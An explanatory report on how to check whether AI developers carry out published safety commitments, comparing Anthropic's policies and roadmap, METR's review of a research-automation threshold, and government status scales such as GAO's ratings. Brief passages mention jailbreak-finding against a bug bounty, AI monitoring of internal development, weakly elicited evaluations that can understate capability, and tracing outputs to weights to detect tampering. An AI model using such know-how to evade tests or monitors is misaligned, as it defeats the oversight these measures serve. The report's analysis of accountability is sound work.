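# Tracking whether published AI safety commitments are carried out

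## What it means to carry out a safety commitment

An AI safety commitment is a published promise by an AI developer to address the dangers of its products, such as by testing a model before release or guarding it against theft. Most commitments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most are also voluntary, so a company that breaks one usually risks bad publicity but no penalty. Carrying out a commitment takes money, staff, written procedures and finally a practice that employees routinely follow. Implementation is the whole process from the announcement to that routine practice, and outsiders cannot see most of it.

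### Where the commitments come from

The first major set came out of the White House in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists them as red-teaming (testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the trained numbers a thief would need to run a copy), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, developing ways to mark AI-generated content, reporting publicly on new models, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined in September, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies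 intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fault the design because nobody created a mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it.

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The text, available in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than its American predecessor. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, describing how it tests frontier models for severe risks and what it does about the results. Each also agreed to name thresholds of intolerable risk, assign roles and sufficient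 resources to the work, and report publicly on implementation, except where publication would add to the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped invent the format. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. This wording is useful because it separates four acts. In the latest voluntary agreement, a White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

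### What would count as keeping the promise

These documents mix several sorts of promise, often inside one paragraph, and each sort calls for its own check.

The easiest commitment to check is a single deliverable with a deadline. One example is the Seoul signatories' promise to publish a framework before the French summit, which an observer can check with only the document and its date. Six of the sixteen original signatories are missing from METR's December 2025 list of frameworks: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Even this check is open to dispute, because someone has to decide what qualifies as a framework. METR includes those of Cohere and NVIDIA but notes that they emphasise domain-specific risks rather than catastrophic risk alone.

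A commitment to a standing practice has no completion date, so an observer has to keep checking it. The 2023 signatories promised red-teaming "for all major public releases of new models within scope". One good test report is little evidence that a company kept this promise, and the observer needs a list of all the releases and a test report for each. In the July 2023 version, a model was "within scope" only if it was more powerful overall than any model anyone had yet released. A company whose models were always slightly weaker than the leader's could therefore release models for years without the promise covering any of them. Wang and colleagues record that the September version compared each new model with the same company's previous best, which closed most of that gap for the companies that signed it.

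Some commitments apply only under certain conditions. The Seoul signatories committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below their thresholds. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

In a resource promise, a company commits an amount of something. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged to use a fifth of the compute it had secured by then for safety research. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Checking such a pledge requires knowing the amount, the total it is a share of, and the period it covers. The commitment in the Seoul text is to "sufficient resources", with no figure, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that a company had broken it.

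Research commitments are hard to assess because a company can fund the work, staff it well and still fail. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a good example. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that would be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, stated "moderate confidence" of success, and said it would judge the result with a report comparing the two sets of findings. It marked the work completed on 6 October. Few research commitments include such a specific test, and without one, a company's claim to have made progress is nearly impossible to dispute.

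### Commitments and goals

A commitment in the strict sense is worded as a promise, and a company that fails to keep it has broken its word. A goal is a published target that the company says it may change or miss without breaking a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the targets in the company's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which the company will openly grade itself.

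Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea for these frameworks, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were always partly meant as forcing functions, and that a promise can serve this purpose without being ironclad if falling short would be embarrassing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic accepts that missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on it. The argument is reasonable, but it works only if somebody notices the miss. A company that sets and grades its own goals, and may also rewrite them, has a good deal of control over how much embarrassment it suffers.

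The line between a commitment and a goal can also blur within one company's documents. Anthropic's policy includes a table of what the company will do once AI dramatically speeds up its research. The entries begin with "We will", and one of them is the jailbreak-finding work just described. According to a footnote, the column summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and from associated documents, but in the roadmap, one of those documents, the same work is a goal. GovAI reads this as a commitment to pursue the goals, which seems right, so Anthropic has promised effort rather than success. Anyone who finds "we will" in a framework has to check where the sentence comes from before deciding whether a failure to deliver would break a commitment.

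### From announced to effective

Between a published promise and a safer model lie several steps, and a company can stop at any of them.

| Link | What has happened | Evidence that would show it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The company has published the promise | A dated copy of the text | Whether anyone has begun work |
| Funded | Managers have set aside money or compute | Budgets, compute allocations, financial filings | Whether the promised work receives it |
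| Staffed | Particular people have the job and the time for it | Reporting lines, headcounts, interviews | Whether their work reaches the models |
| Operational | Staff regularly use the practice on the systems that the promise names | Test logs, access records, test dates beside release dates | Whether the practice catches what it should |
| Effective | The practice achieves the safety result | Serious attempts to defeat it, incident records, repeat tests by outsiders | Whether the result will hold for the next model |

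Even the first row takes some care because Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Any description of what Anthropic promised therefore needs a date.

Counting a safety commitment as carried out once it is announced can be a mistake, because companies may not act on it for months. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

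Staffing claims raise a different difficulty. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next frontier model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. Outsiders can't see the headcount either. Even if the transfers took place exactly as described, they would establish the third link of the chain but nothing about the fourth. Amodei also said that more than 18,000 security issues had been found and fixed, which comes closer to showing work in operation but doesn't show how many issues remain.

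People most easily take for granted the step from operational to effective. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that some of its capability evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods that draw out the most a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Staff had run the tests, but a test without those techniques can make a dangerous model look harmless, in which case the practice is operational but not effective. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. It was assessing its own tests, although it deserves credit for publishing the shortfall.

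Practices also don't always pass through the links of the chain in order. A company may have been red-teaming its models long before it signed a promise to do so, in which case the promise changed nothing. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether they acted differently than they would have without the commitment. Links can also be lost after they are in place, as when a team loses its budget or a company drops a test because a release is urgent. Companies keep much of the relevant material private, so the lack of a public record for a link is weak evidence that the link is missing.

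### Promises whose condition has not arisen

A conditional promise is hard to track in this way. Until the condition arises, which can take years, a company that has made every preparation to stop has the same record as one that has made none, and both can truthfully claim never to have broken their word.

A company can replace a commitment before the threshold that triggers it is crossed, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research. In May 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. On 10 February 2026 it determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced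 the whole policy, which had bound the company regardless of what its rivals did. The new policy separates plans that Anthropic expects to carry out alone from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

The new policy also redefined the threshold. Anthropic would now meet it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the baseline rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, and progress compounds. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain in all, a doubled year has to bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

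In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared a private version of the report, found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97 and that most of the researchers concerned, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards "not yet". On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for those models. Outsiders therefore know that the threshold has been met but cannot check the forecasts behind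 that statement.

The promise had changed before its condition was met, so nobody will learn how the company would have behaved at this threshold under the older wording. The company also decided when the condition was met. The plans that now apply are security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and published reports on all of these.

An observer can look for evidence of preparation before a promise's condition is met. Under the Seoul text, companies should monitor how close their models are to a threshold, an ongoing practice that leaves evidence. The observer can check whether the company runs the measurements, whether the threshold is defined clearly enough for two people to reach the same answer, whether the safeguards exist yet, and who has the authority to stop a training run. These checks distinguish companies that have prepared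 from those that have not, but they don't prove that a company will stop.

### Strong, kept, and useful

Disputes about commitments often confuse three questions: how strong the promise is, whether the company is keeping it, and whether keeping it reduces risk. The answer to one often doesn't settle the others. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted to finishing a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. This broke the letter of the policy but, by the company's account, posed minimal risk. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, which made the promise easier to keep but weaker. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. A company with a single medical research project could claim to keep the eighth White House commitment, which is to support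 AI work on society's greatest challenges.

People arguing over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite are mostly answering different questions. Anthropic defends the change by arguing about risk. It says that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the world may end up less safe, though it admits that this situation has not yet arisen. Tech Trenches criticizes the strength of the company's related pledge of June 2026, to slow down only if every rival did the same. It calls this a pledge "that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. This criticism is correct whether or not Anthropic is right about risk, because a promise that depends on competitors is weaker than one that does not. Whether the stronger promise would have made anyone safer depends on how rivals respond when a leading company stops, and we cannot determine that from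 a record of kept or broken promises.

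## Status scales used in public project reporting

People who follow dozens of commitments at once usually use a status scale, which is a fixed set of labels, such as "in progress" or "completed", with rules for assigning them. Governments, charities and software projects have used such scales for years, and people who track AI commitments mostly borrow from them. They make mistakes when they overlook what each scale measures. Because the scales measure different things, one project can correctly have several labels that seem to contradict each other. A red, amber or green rating is usually a forecast, while a completion label describes what somebody has done so far. Implementation stages track the funding and staff supporting a practice, and software stages show whether a feature has met written criteria for maturity.

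### Red, amber and green forecasts

The UK's Government Major Projects Portfolio lists the government's largest and most complex projects, from nuclear submarines to welfare reform. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) oversees it. Each project gets a "delivery confidence assessment", a judgement of how likely it is to meet its objectives on time and within budget. NISTA's guide for review teams, *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews*, defines the ratings. Green means that success "appears highly likely" and no major outstanding issue appears to threaten it. Amber means that success "appears feasible" but there are already significant issues, which look resolvable if managers act promptly. Red means that success "appears to be unachievable" because of major issues that don't look manageable at this stage.

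All three definitions are about the future, so a project can be green before anything is built or red when it is nearly finished. In its latest annual report, NISTA (2026) describes the ratings as snapshots of likelihood that do not fully reflect performance, and adds that a red rating doesn't mean a project will fail. At the end of March 2026, the portfolio held 189 projects: 29 green, 109 amber, 34 red and 17 exempt.

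The senior responsible owner, the official who answers for the project, submits a colour rating every quarter. NISTA publishes that rating unless it has actively supported or reviewed the project in the previous six months, in which case it publishes its own. The totals therefore mix self-assessments with outside judgements. Australia's government counts the two separately. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key figures*, 80.3 per cent of the digital projects in its top two tiers had an independent rating in 2025 and 18.3 per cent had a self-assessment.

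British reviewers judge a project against the most recently approved version of its plan. A red project can therefore return to green after officials approve a later date and a bigger budget, even if no more work has been done. This is officially called "re-baselining", and the definition of red mentions it as a likely remedy. The practice makes sense for managers, who need to know whether the current plan will work, but it makes the ratings a poor guide for members of the public who want to know whether the government kept its original promise.

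The three-colour scale is also rather coarse. Until April 2021 it had five steps, including amber/red for projects whose success was in doubt. Reviewers now have to rate such a project either amber (feasible) or red (unachievable), which may help explain why 58 per cent of the portfolio is amber.

The scale also has no label for projects that have ended. Forty-two projects left the portfolio during the year. Of these, 26 reported that they had delivered their objectives, seven closed early, eight no longer met the criteria for inclusion, and one was replaced by a successor. The colours alone would not have shown why any of them left. In April 2026 NISTA refocused the portfolio on about 80 projects and left departments to manage the others, so roughly a hundred more left the central list whether or not they were finished.

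### Completion labels from outsiders

The Open Government Partnership is an international body whose member governments publish plans for becoming more transparent. Researchers for its Independent Reporting Mechanism judge how far each government has carried out each commitment. Their basic labels are "not started", "limited", "substantial" and "complete". They have also separately judged how far a commitment made government more open, because a ministry can complete a commitment to publish a web page without giving the public information it needs.

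The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracks its recommendations with the labels "open", "open – partially addressed", "closed – implemented" and "closed – not implemented". It publishes the labels in a table with the name of the agency and the text of the recommendation. GAO closes a recommendation as implemented only when its staff agree that the agency's actions meet the recommendation's intent, so the agency's own announcement that it has finished is not enough. "Closed – not implemented" is especially useful because it leaves a public record that a recommendation was not carried out. However, it doesn't distinguish agencies that refused from agencies whose circumstances changed.

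The end points of these scales are fairly clear, but two careful people will disagree about the middle ratings because there is no natural boundary between "limited" and "substantial". Most commitments are in the middle of the scale for most of their duration.

### Stages of implementation

The National Implementation Research Network, a group at the University of North Carolina, studies how schools, clinics and social services take up new practices, and divides the process into four stages. During exploration, an organisation works out whether it needs the practice and whether the practice would fit. During installation, it finds the money, hires and trains staff, and sets up procedures and data systems. Initial implementation begins when the first staff use the practice, often clumsily. By full implementation, the practice is routine, which the network's rule of thumb defines as at least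 half of the intended staff using it as designed. The organisation's own implementation team usually decides which stage it has reached, so these labels need an outside check as much as the colour ratings assigned by project owners do.

The installation stage fills a gap in the other scales. A company in this stage may have spent a lot of money but have no results yet, and a tracker with only "not started" and "in progress" cannot distinguish it from a company that has held one meeting.

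The installation stage can last for years. In 2022, the Pentagon gave an office the job of overseeing its responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports from a GAO review that the office had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. A completion tracker could have marked "assign an office to oversee responsible AI" as complete in 2022, although the office's staffing was still in the installation stage nearly four years later.

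### Software stages with written criteria

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs across many computers, and its developers label each new feature alpha, beta or stable. Alpha features are usually off by default, may contain bugs, and may be removed in a later version. Developers have properly tested beta features and intend to keep them, though the details may change. Users can rely on stable features through many future versions.

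The promotion procedure is more useful to copy than the labels. A feature's developers write a proposal that gives the criteria for each promotion, such as which tests the feature must pass or what user feedback they need. The group responsible for that part of the code must approve the promotion, and so must reviewers who check that the feature is ready for live systems. Because the criteria are recorded beforehand, it is hard to weaken them quietly once the results are in. Each proposal also includes a dated history and has its own status, such as "deferred", "rejected", "withdrawn" or "replaced".

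Kubernetes also had a problem that any scale with a comfortable middle label will have, which is that items stay at that label too long. Its interface for routing incoming web traffic was in beta for about five years, even though many people depended on it. In 2020 the maintainers adopted a rule that gives a beta interface about nine months to become stable or move to a new beta version before they begin to retire it. AI companies could use a similar rule for pilots.

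Software stages describe only how mature the software is, much as technology readiness levels do for hardware, so a feature can be stable even when the team maintaining it has shrunk to one volunteer.

### What happened when auditors rated the same projects

The best evidence on the accuracy of such labels comes from the federal IT Dashboard, a website where the US government has reported on its major information technology investments since 2009. Each agency's chief information officer rates its investments from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk), and the Dashboard shows 1 and 2 as red, 3 as yellow, and 4 and 5 as green. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) compared the officers' ratings with GAO's own for 95 investments at 15 agencies, each with at least 80 per cent of its 2015 budget going to development. GAO used the officers' ratings from April 2015, the month its audit began, to limit the audit's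 influence on them. It based its own ratings mainly on the agencies' risk registers, in which project staff score each risk for probability and impact, and also used cost and schedule data, briefings to review boards and earlier audits.

GAO saw more risk than the officer did in 60 cases, the same risk in 22 and less in 13. Its counts by colour are more telling:

| Officer's rating | Investments | GAO: green | GAO: yellow | GAO: red |
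|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 61 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| Yellow | 22 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Red | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| All | 95 | 15 | 44 | 36 |

GAO agreed with only 10 of the officers' 61 green ratings. It gave red ratings to 38 per cent of the projects the officers had rated green, 41 per cent of those they had rated yellow and 33 per cent of those they had rated red, so the officers' ratings were almost useless for predicting whether GAO would find serious problems.

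Researchers who compare two raters usually correct for chance matches. If both sets of ratings were shuffled at random, keeping the number of each colour the same, the expected share of matches would be (61 × 15 + 22 × 44 + 12 × 36) ÷ 95², or 25.7 per cent, which is about 24 investments. The ratings actually matched on 22, or 23.2 per cent. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that could exist beyond chance, which here gives (0.232 − 0.257) ÷ (1 − 0.257), or about −0.03. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

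This measures disagreement and doesn't prove that the officers were wrong. GAO did not check which investments later failed. It concedes that officers could have had information it lacked, and officials at one department told it that project teams sometimes inflate risk scores to get their managers' attention. The Department of Defense regards all its major investments as inherently high-risk and rates them relative to that baseline, so a green rating there means something different from a green rating elsewhere. In a strict test of coder agreement, two trained people would apply the same definitions to the same file. GAO and the officers often used different definitions and files, as a company and a critic normally do when they label the same safety commitment.

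Old ratings explain only some of the disagreement. Agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings in April, and GAO's ratings matched only 5 of those, compared with 17 of the 55 that were up to date. Defense, which updated its ratings twice a year, accounted for 25 of those 40. Using its June ratings would have raised the number of matches for Defense from 4 to 10. But GAO disagreed with more than two-thirds of the up-to-date ratings as well.

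Agencies had also been rating different things. Six checked whether a project had a current risk log and a plan for each risk, without assessing the risks themselves, and GAO's ratings matched theirs for 2 of 14 investments. This mistake is easy to repeat with AI companies, because outsiders can often confirm that a risk procedure exists but can seldom see its results. Ratings may also match by coincidence. The Department of the Interior and GAO both rated a wildfire reporting system yellow, the department because required documents were missing and GAO because of cost and schedule variances.

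GAO rated projects as riskier than the officers did nearly five times as often as it rated them less risky, an imbalance that is harder to attribute to confusion. GAO's method may have been harsh, but the officers were rating projects they oversaw, on a public website, where a poor rating could bring unwelcome attention. The Department of Defense gave no investment a red rating between June 2009 and March 2012, and GAO had found that the department's ratings took into account how likely the White House budget office was to intervene.

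An earlier GAO review, in 2013, had more favorable results than the 2016 comparison. Of the officers' ratings for 80 investments, it found 53 consistent with the risk, 20 partly consistent and 7 inconsistent. The 2016 sample contained only projects still mostly in development, where risk is harder to judge, so neither figure is a general error rate for self-assigned labels. After the 2016 comparison, GAO made 25 recommendations to the agencies. By December 2018 they had fully implemented 14, according to GAO's *Improving the Management of IT Acquisitions and Operations*.

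### One pledge on five scales

The scales can rate the same progress differently. In an invented example, an AI company pledges in January that by the end of June it will have a team of 20 and a system that monitors all four of its models for dangerous use. By mid-May it has hired 12 people and is piloting the system on one model.

| Scale | Label in mid-May | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery confidence | Amber or red | The company is behind on hiring, and the colour depends on whether its plan to catch up is realistic |
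| Open Government Partnership | "Limited" or "substantial" | It has 60 per cent of the staff but covers a quarter of the models |
| GAO | "Open – partially addressed" | It has acted, but has not yet done what it promised |
| Implementation stages | Initial implementation | Staff have begun to use the system, although some hiring is left over from installation |
| Kubernetes | Alpha | The system is on trial in one place and the company could still drop it |

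The colour depends on facts that outsiders rarely have. The company has hired fewer than three people a month and now needs eight in six weeks, about double the pace. An outsider who knows only this would choose red. But the hiring manager may have seven signed contracts with June start dates, and would then choose amber. Both would be following NISTA's definitions, under which a project behind schedule is amber if it has "realistic plans to recover" and red if it will probably finish late.

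Coders rating completion would disagree about whether to pick "substantial" based on the number of staff hired or "limited" based on the number of models covered. GAO's broader label avoids this disagreement, but it would have been the same whether two people had been hired or nineteen.

If the system runs reliably on all four models at the end of June with the same 12 people, it will have moved up to beta or stable on the software scale, but its GAO label won't change because the company promised 20 staff. Whether that label is too strict depends on why the pledge included the number. If 20 was a guess at what the system would need, the company has done what it promised with fewer people. But the shortfall matters if the other eight were going to investigate the system's alerts, because nobody is doing that work.

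If the company instead moved its deadline to December, its delivery-confidence rating could turn green the same day, but no other label would change. If it dropped the project in July, GAO's staff would eventually write "closed – not implemented" and Kubernetes developers would mark the proposal "withdrawn". A delivery-confidence tracker would no longer list the project, and the implementation stages have no label for abandoned projects.

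### When a government marks its own plan "met"

In January 2025 the UK government committed to 50 actions to expand the country's use and development of AI. A year later, it reported in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report that it had met 38 of them. An online dashboard tracks the individual actions, but the report's text does not define "met".

The evidence in the report is very uneven. Some of it concerns services in regular use, such as AI assistance with a third of the health service's chest X-rays (2.4 million scans). Another achievement is a call for evidence about a proposed scheme for trying out AI products under supervision. Whatever status label the AI tutoring action carries, the report is inconsistent about whether trials in schools had started. The technology secretary's foreword describes the government as launching the trials, but the main text describes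 it as announcing them, with tenders to follow by March 2026.

Outside readers mostly accepted the count but disputed its importance. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gave the government "a solid C", perhaps a B minus, and noted that it had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, was friendlier but made a similar point. Its *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) reports the most notable progress in foundations such as compute planning and new institutions, and describes many of the actions closest to real-world impact, such as expanding pilots nationwide, as still under way. Li is blunter in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*: "If success were measured by activity, Britain would be leading the world."

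Some of this criticism is unfair to the government. If an action was to designate zones for data centres, designating five of them meets it, even though nobody has finished building there. But the same status label covers both the designated zones and the X-ray service that doctors already use, and the total of 38 counts both.

Outsiders scored the comparable American plan, with very different results. As of 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) classed 7 of 103 recommendations as completed, 54 as partially implemented, 9 as in progress and 33 as not publicly verifiable. To count as completed, a recommendation needed only a finished "public administrative output", such as a published document. The Wilson Center found the record strongest where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing something, and weaker where the work depended on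 construction, money from Congress or other parties' agreement. For instance, it credited the government's AI testing centre with several published model evaluations but found no public record of how agencies use the results.

The British result of 38 out of 50 and the American result of 7 out of 103 are not directly comparable. The plans differ, the British government graded itself, and an item it marked "met" might well have been marked "partially implemented" on the American scale. The Wilson Center's most useful label is "not publicly verifiable". A third of the recommendations fall under it, and without it, a tracker would have had to guess whether anyone was working on them.

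### Rules for a scale that outsiders can use

Each label needs a written definition and a minimum evidence requirement, both set before the work starts. In the invented example, "operational" could require logs that show the system running on all four models for 30 consecutive days. Staff and system should have separate labels, because people could disagree over whether a combined label should be "limited" or "substantial". NISTA's reviewers consider staffing, schedule and costs separately but do not have to record a colour for each, so their single rating may not show which of these is in trouble. Forecasts should be in a separate column from what has already happened.

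The label should also include the date and the name of whoever assigned it. "Completed, according to the company" and "completed, according to an auditor who read the logs" are different findings, and when Anthropic marks an item on its own safety roadmap as completed, that is the first kind. The date matters because labels become outdated, as Defense's did. A tracker could mark any label more than three months old as out of date, a reasonable interval for an industry that releases models every few weeks.

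A status scale needs separate labels for "changed" and "abandoned" commitments. A company that moves a deadline, narrows the scope or lowers a number has changed its commitment, and the entry should show the old wording beside the new. A company that stops work has abandoned its commitment, whatever the reason. Without these labels, trackers record changed commitments as kept and leave abandoned ones "in progress" indefinitely. For example, Anthropic's extension of its testing interval from three months to six would count as "changed", and readers could judge the reason for themselves.

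A tracker has to keep its history, including entries that someone would like to remove. The US Department of Energy once reclassified several supercomputers from information technology to facilities, and the Department of Commerce did something similar with its satellite ground systems. Both sets of projects dropped off the federal IT Dashboard, although the Government Accountability Office considered them clearly information technology. The Social Security Administration reset its cost and schedule targets every year, which made slippage harder to spot. A tracker can guard against both problems by measuring progress against the original list and dates, with later versions shown alongside.

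The extra labels in these rules create more borderline cases, and a strict demand for public evidence would penalise a company for keeping its security measures secret, even though secrecy is often right. Companies can give evidence of confidential work to a named outside assessor instead. If there is no such assessor, the label should be "not publicly verifiable". Under these rules, if the invented company moved its deadline to December, its entry for staff would read: "Changed on 30 June. Promised 20 by June, now 20 by December. 12 in post, according to the company; no outside check."

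## What companies report about their own progress

Most of what the public knows about how companies put their safety commitments into practice comes from the companies themselves. Some publish little more than lists of achievements, while others set dated goals and record every change. The most detailed account is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a web page where the company has set 12 goals for itself since February 2026 and reported what happened to them.

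### How goals replaced a promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause rather than accept too much risk, but an escape clause in a footnote made this promise weaker than many people thought. As GovAI recounts, the 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival on course to cause a catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic also came to see that the promise gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

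Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise to pause. The company still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents, points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that neither promise covers the situation he considers most likely, a close race against a competitor with weaker safeguards.

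Anthropic replaced the old promise with two publications. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous its models are and explain why it is going ahead with them. Its roadmap sets out what it plans to improve. The roadmap's goals are not commitments, but Anthropic does commit to maintaining a roadmap, publishing a redacted version and giving updates on whether it achieves the goals. Its Risk Reports must also discuss any goal it fails to meet.

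About once a year, Anthropic also pays for an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published its updates. But version 3.0 of the policy limits the review to procedure, so the reviewer does not have to assess the quality of the work behind a "completed" label.

### What is on the roadmap

Every goal on Anthropic's roadmap has a target date and a description of the intended work. For many goals, the company also said how confident it was of meeting them. It was "highly confident" about the two goals due first, which required it only to start some projects and write an internal report. It was mostly "moderately" confident about harder research.

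Anthropic's change log gives the date of each change and usually the reason, and an archive page, *Previous goals*, preserves the earlier wording. The log includes even small corrections, such as one on 29 July to a deadline that the page had given as 15 September instead of 30 September. Anthropic leaves some material out of the public version to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the full version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board.

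| Goal | Set in 2026 | Original target | Changes | Outcome by 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start security "moonshot" projects | February | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed by 2 April |
| Moonshot: mock-up of a high-security research environment, phase 1 | April | 15 May 2026 | Target moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Moonshot: prototype for tracing outputs to a model's weights | April | 30 September 2026 | Renamed in October | "Broadly achieved", and "in full" |
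| Report on data retention | February | 1 April 2026 | None | Report finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Roadmap for policymakers | February | 1 July 2026 | None of significance | Fulfilled by 8 July, in Anthropic's view |
| Keeping training in line with Claude's Constitution | February | 1 October 2026 | Rule for updating the public text reworded in July | Retired on 19 October |
| Internal red-teaming | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October |
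| Automated investigation of attacks | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of internal development ("eyes on everything") | February | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| General security improvements ("leveling up across the board") | February | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | October | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
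| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | October | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |

Anthropic has closed seven of the 12 goals. It considers six achieved and none missed. The seventh concerned the published principles for its Claude models. Anthropic retired that goal 18 days after the target date, and had by then stopped routinely running one of the checks it had planned. A stricter scorer would probably have called the goal partly met.

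The open goals matter more than their dates suggest. When Anthropic wrote the roadmap, it thought AI might be able to automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027, and it expected to achieve most of the goals by then. But about seven weeks before the target date for "eyes on everything", which is part of its plan for the automated research threshold, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met.

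### The security moonshots

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not built to withstand sophisticated insiders or state hackers with novel attack methods. The moonshot projects explore unconventional ways of stopping such attackers. The first goal was to choose and start one to three projects by 1 April, with further goals and a timeline for each. Anthropic listed seven candidates but left itself free to choose others.

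By 2 April the company had begun two projects, so it marked the goal completed. One project, from the list, was a very small mock-up of the company's research systems under extreme security, meant to find out what such security would involve and how much it would slow people down. The other, which wasn't on the list, was "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that the company can verify which weights produced them. This would reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered the model. At this stage, "completed" meant that work had started, so a reader who saw only the words "moonshot projects: completed" could easily have thought the projects were finished.

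Each project then got its own goal. For the mock-up, Anthropic promised to complete a first phase by 15 May, consisting of an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September, extending the time allowed from six weeks to six months. It said it wanted to concentrate people and resources on its broader security goal, which it expected to do more for safety. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

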